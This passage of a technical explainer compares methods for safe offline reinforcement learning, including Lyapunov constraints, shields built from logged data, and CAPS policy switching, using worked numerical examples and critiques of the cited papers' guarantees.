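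The constraint is even stricter in longer processes. Suppose the clinic also stocks a dangerous drug. A policy could give the harmless drug today and the dangerous one at every later visit, so the greatest possible harm is high even when today's drug is harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* warns that this kind of rule may be too restrictive. It also limits its guarantees to a fixed number of steps, because the chance of an eventual violation is often 1.

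One remedy is to remove the dangerous drug from the clinic first. The recursion then takes its maximum over the remaining drugs, and the bound covers every policy limited to them. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach by using an upper bound on risk to construct a restricted process in which every memoryless policy (one that depends only on the current state) meets the limit.

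The last row of the table suggests another approach. The doctor's average harm can be computed directly from the log, and hidden knowledge doesn't bias it as long as the doctor keeps making the decisions. If one policy is known to be safe, a learner can look for improvements to it that keep total harm within the limit.

### Lyapunov constraints

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from such a baseline policy. They take the Lyapunov function from control theory, where it tracks the energy that a system gradually loses, and use it to set a limit on future harm from each state.

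Let d be the harm at each step and d₀ the limit on expected total harm. The function L must be 0 when the process ends and at most d₀ at the start, and the baseline must satisfy the inequality below in every state. The method then permits any policy π that also satisfies it:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big]\;\le\;L(s)$$

The expected harm now, plus the expected allowance afterwards, can't exceed the current allowance. (Chow and colleagues attach harm to states alone, but the inequality also works when harm depends on the action.)

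Every permitted policy π meets the limit, by the Bellman-inequality argument with π's own update in place of the maximum. Applying that update to L never raises it, and repeated updates converge to D^π, the policy's true expected harm. So D^π is at most L in every state, and at most d₀ at the start. The learner can therefore choose its actions separately in each state without breaking the limit on the total.

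The simplest choice for L is the baseline's own expected harm, but it leaves any spare budget unused. Suppose a clinic's usual drug causes an expected harm of 0.01 at each of ten visits, a total of 0.10, and the limit is 0.20. A more effective drug causes 0.05 per visit. If L is 0.01 times the number of visits left, the policy can't use the more effective drug at any visit.

To use the spare 0.10, Chow and colleagues add an extra allowance ε(s) to the baseline's harm:

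$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_t \big(d(s_t,a_t)+\varepsilon(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s\Big]$$

where π_B is the baseline. If the extra allowance is 0.01 per visit, L is 0.02 times the number of visits left. The policy can then use the better drug up to a quarter of the time, since 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.02.

Chow and colleagues divide the spare budget among states by choosing the extra allowances with the largest sum, which gives everything to the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline reaches that state in 1% of runs, a spare budget of 0.10 becomes an allowance of 10 there, which is enough to remove the constraint in that state. Their neural versions instead spread the budget evenly, dividing it by the expected length of a run.

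Each improved policy can become the next baseline. With a known model, Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence meets the limit and performs at least as well as the previous one. The sequence may still not reach the best safe policy. They guarantee optimality only when the baseline is close to that policy, which is hard to check without knowing the policy.

The Lyapunov method was tested on a 25-by-25 grid where a robot had up to 200 steps and a budget of at most five obstacle crossings on average. A simpler method divides this budget equally over the steps, so each step may have at most a 2.5% chance of ending on an obstacle. The robot can then almost never cross an obstacle on purpose, although the full budget allows five crossings. This method and a similar one stayed safe but barely improved on the baseline. Policy iteration with Lyapunov constraints stayed within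 the limit and performed well at every obstacle density.

### When the model comes from a log

The proof requires the true transition probabilities. If the learner replaces them with estimates, a policy can pass the estimated inequality and fail the real one. Adding error bars, as in optimistic value iteration, restores the guarantee:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\overline d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')+b(s,a)\Big]\;\le\;L(s)$$

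where d̄ is an upper limit on the harm and the bonus b covers errors in the transitions. This version is a deduction, not a result that Chow and colleagues prove. If L comes from the same log, b must also allow for that dependence.

The margin for statistical error counts against the allowance for harm. In the ten-visit example, suppose the log contains 10,000 uses of the usual drug at each visit. The 95% upper limit on its harm is then 0.022 per visit, which is above the allowance of 0.02, so no policy passes. If the log instead contains 100,000 uses of the usual drug and 1,000 of the better one, the limits are 0.014 and 0.089 respectively, and the policy may use the better drug 8% of the time. The method assigns the maximum harm of 1 to a drug that the log never contains, so the policy could use such a drug only 0.6% of the time. With little data, then, this method permits only policies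 close to the baseline, or none at all.

With confounding, even the baseline policy may be unsafe, because a program that chooses each action as often as the doctor did lacks the unrecorded information the doctor used. In the one-step case, the doctor harmed 4% of patients, but such a program could harm up to 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.80 ≈ 35%.

Neural networks add further errors. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) extend the method to continuous actions and acknowledge that its claim of safety during training does not account for approximation errors. They add a safeguard that reduces harm, but only after a policy has exceeded the limit. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) say it is still an open problem whether learned Lyapunov functions are valid under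 approximation or when the data differ from the conditions of use.

### Shields built from a log

A shield removes unsafe actions before a policy chooses among the rest. Most shields require a known model of the process. Galesloot and colleagues build one from a log, using the interval model of transition probabilities described earlier. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

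For each action, they compute a lower bound on the best chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. Targets have a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0. Elsewhere,

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\underline V(s'),\qquad \underline V(s)=\max_a\underline Q(s,a)$$

where p ranges over the probabilities that fit the intervals. The minimum assumes the least favourable transitions, and the maximum assumes the safest later actions. The shield allows an action if its lower bound is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

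The list of possible transitions can make up for missing data. An untried action passes if every state it could lead to has a high enough value. But if it could lead directly to an unsafe state, the worst case puts nearly all of the probability on that state, and the action fails.

Even good actions need many observations to pass. Frozen Lake, one of the test problems, has 64 states, four actions and up to three next states per action, so the accepted error of 10% is split across as many as 768 transitions. Consider an action that reaches the target 95% of the time and an unsafe state otherwise. With θ at 0.2, it needs about 215 observations to pass, even if its estimated success rate is exactly right.

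Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action the shield allows has a true best chance of at least 1 − θ. Their proof assumes that each state has at least one such action. If no action in a state passes the shield's test, the program allows the actions within a tolerance κ of the best one, and the guarantee does not cover that state.

The implementation also differs from the proof. Hoeffding's inequality justifies intervals centred on the observed frequency, but the program centres them on an estimate that adds imaginary observations to every possible outcome. In Frozen Lake, it adds four to each, so if ten real attempts all lead to the same state and two others are possible, the estimate is 14/22, or 64%, instead of 100%. The shift matters little in a large log, but a strict guarantee would require centring the intervals on the observed frequency or widening them.

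### Shielded policy improvement and its results

The shield limits which actions are available, so another method is needed to select among them. Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB, which keeps the old policy's probabilities for rarely logged actions. On its own, SPIBB would also keep the old policy's rare mistakes.

The shielded version first sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and divides that probability equally among the allowed actions. If the old policy picks X 70% of the time, Y 20% and Z 10%, and the shield forbids Z, the shielded policy picks X 75% of the time and Y 25%. SPIBB then improves on the shielded policy, and its performance guarantee is relative to that policy, which may earn less reward than the original.

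They tested it on four problems, with 1,000 runs for each setting:

| Problem | States | Danger | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 50 | Five trap states | 0.20 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | A boat going over a waterfall | 0.20 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Holes in the ice | 0.20 |
| Pacman | About 118,000 | Two moving ghosts | 0.01 |

Shielding generally improved rewards most when the log was small. In Pacman, at every log size, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average reward than unshielded runs as a whole. In Frozen Lake, shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative average reward. In the random processes, even the shielded policies started with rewards slightly below zero, because many actions carry some risk of a trap.

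These results are strong evidence about reward but weaker evidence for the safety guarantee. Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by whether the average reward is negative. A negative average does imply unsafe outcomes in these problems, but a policy can also have unsafe outcomes when its average is positive. For example, a policy that reaches the goal nine times in ten, earning 1 each time, and otherwise falls in a hole, losing 1, averages 0.8.

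The proof's assumption is also most likely to fail on the small logs, so the results there probably depend largely on the tolerance rule. The paper lists this tolerance as both 0.05 and 0.5 for Wet Chicken, and the larger value would allow far riskier actions.

As the logs grew, the shielded starting policy became worse in some problems. When θ is fixed, more data narrows the intervals, so the shield allows riskier actions. A worst-case risk limit of 20% is therefore much stricter for a small log than for a large one.

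### How allowed actions add up to an unsafe policy

The more basic limitation is that the shield's guarantee applies to the safest continuation after an action, which the policy may not follow. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a tempting action causes an accident 10% of the time, and a perfectly safe way to finish is available afterwards. With θ at 0.2, the shield allows the tempting action every time, because taking it once and then finishing safely avoids an accident 90% of the time. But a policy that takes it at all ten steps has only a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of avoiding an accident.

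Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable. They call a policy safe if it uses only allowed actions, but the example shows that such a policy can be far from meeting a 20% limit on its total risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a memoryless shield for the same reason and notes that a shielded policy may still reach a state with no sufficiently safe action.

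One solution, from *RECREG* (2026), is to give each step its own risk budget and rely on a safe policy that can take over. The total risk is at most 20% if the budgets add up to at most 20% and the safe policy's own risk from the start is also at most 20%. In the example, this would allow the tempting action twice.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports that no shield can combine the strongest safety guarantee with the strongest guarantee of leaving safe policies alone. This is partly because a shield observes only a single run, so its decisions depend on an assumption about the paths that the run didn't take. The paper's optimistic shield starts with a budget equal to the accepted risk minus the lowest achievable risk, and intervenes once the policy has used it up. This budget resembles the spare budget in the Lyapunov method, which is the limit minus the expected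 harm of a safe policy.

### Switching policies under a cost limit

The acceptable amount of harm sometimes changes after training. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train several policies from a log, including one that maximises reward and one that minimises cost. Their method, CAPS, switches between them as follows:

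1. Add the cost so far to the estimated cost of taking each policy's proposed action and then following the cost-minimising policy.
2. Reject the proposals whose total exceeds the limit κ (a different quantity from the shield's tolerance).
3. Take the remaining proposal with the highest estimated reward, or the one with the lowest estimated cost if none remains.

If the cost limit is 5 and the run has already accumulated a cost of 3, an action with an expected future cost of 1.5 passes and one with 2.5 fails. Changing the limit doesn't require retraining.

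Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on expected cost, assuming that the least-cost estimates are exact. From step t of a process with T steps, the expected future cost is at most

$$\max\{V_t^c(s),\;\kappa-c_{<t}\}+(T-t)\,\varepsilon$$

where V^c is the lowest achievable cost and c_{<t} is the cost so far. Here ε limits how much the lowest achievable cost can vary between the possible next states after a single action. In a process without randomness, ε is 0, and the policy meets the limit whenever that is possible.

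When accidents are random, the guarantee can be too loose to rule anything out. In the ten-step example, if an accident costs 1 and ends the run, and the limit is 0.2, CAPS allows the tempting action at every step until an accident happens, because the cost so far is 0 and the action adds an expected cost of only 0.1. CAPS counts past costs but not past risks that didn't lead to an accident, so the expected cost of the whole run is 0.65, above the limit. The theorem still holds because ε is 1 and the bound is 10.2, but the cost can never exceed 1 anyway.

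The better version of CAPS met the cost limits in 34 of 38 simulated tasks. Each result is an average over three limits, so a task can count as a success even if CAPS violated the tightest one. In a separate test with stricter limits, the same version met them in only 18 tasks.

Its cost estimates have no error bars, and they are least reliable for actions outside the log. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) addresses this by raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit, so the learner treats them as unsafe. A second network, trained on the logged actions, detects which actions are unfamiliar.

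In the CAPS comparison, this method met the cost limits in 20 of the 38 tasks. Nine of those were driving tasks in which its normalised reward was slightly below zero, so it stayed safe there by doing very little. In one robot task, its cost was more than 12 times the limit. Raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions doesn't correct errors in the estimates for familiar ones.

### Choosing between the methods

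The methods differ most in what happens when the log is thin:

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | When coverage is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm bound over all policies | Known range of harm and valid bounds from the log | Harm stays within the limit whatever follows | Forbids nearly everything |
| Lyapunov constraints | Safe baseline and a known model, or valid error bars | Each permitted policy meets the total limit | With error bars, stays near the baseline or permits nothing; without them, may exceed the limit |
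| Shield from a log | No confounding, known unsafe states, complete list of transitions, a safe enough action in every state | Each allowed action leaves a safe enough continuation | Forbids too much, then uses a tolerance rule without a guarantee |
| CAPS | Exact least-cost values | Expected cost within the limit, or as low as possible, plus an allowance for randomness | Can allow harmful actions because of errors in the estimates |

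A designer can also use a shield or CAPS to choose a policy, then check that policy on data that wasn't used to choose it. If the log is unconfounded, the designer can use half of it to choose the policy and the other half to compute an upper bound on the policy's harm. Because the policy doesn't depend on the second half, the check needs no correction for all the policies the designer might have chosen.

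The drawback is a smaller sample. In the one-step case, the reserved half would contain about 40 uses of drug a. If harm occurred in 2 of them, the 95% Hoeffding limit would rise from 0.187 to 0.24, and drug a would no longer pass.
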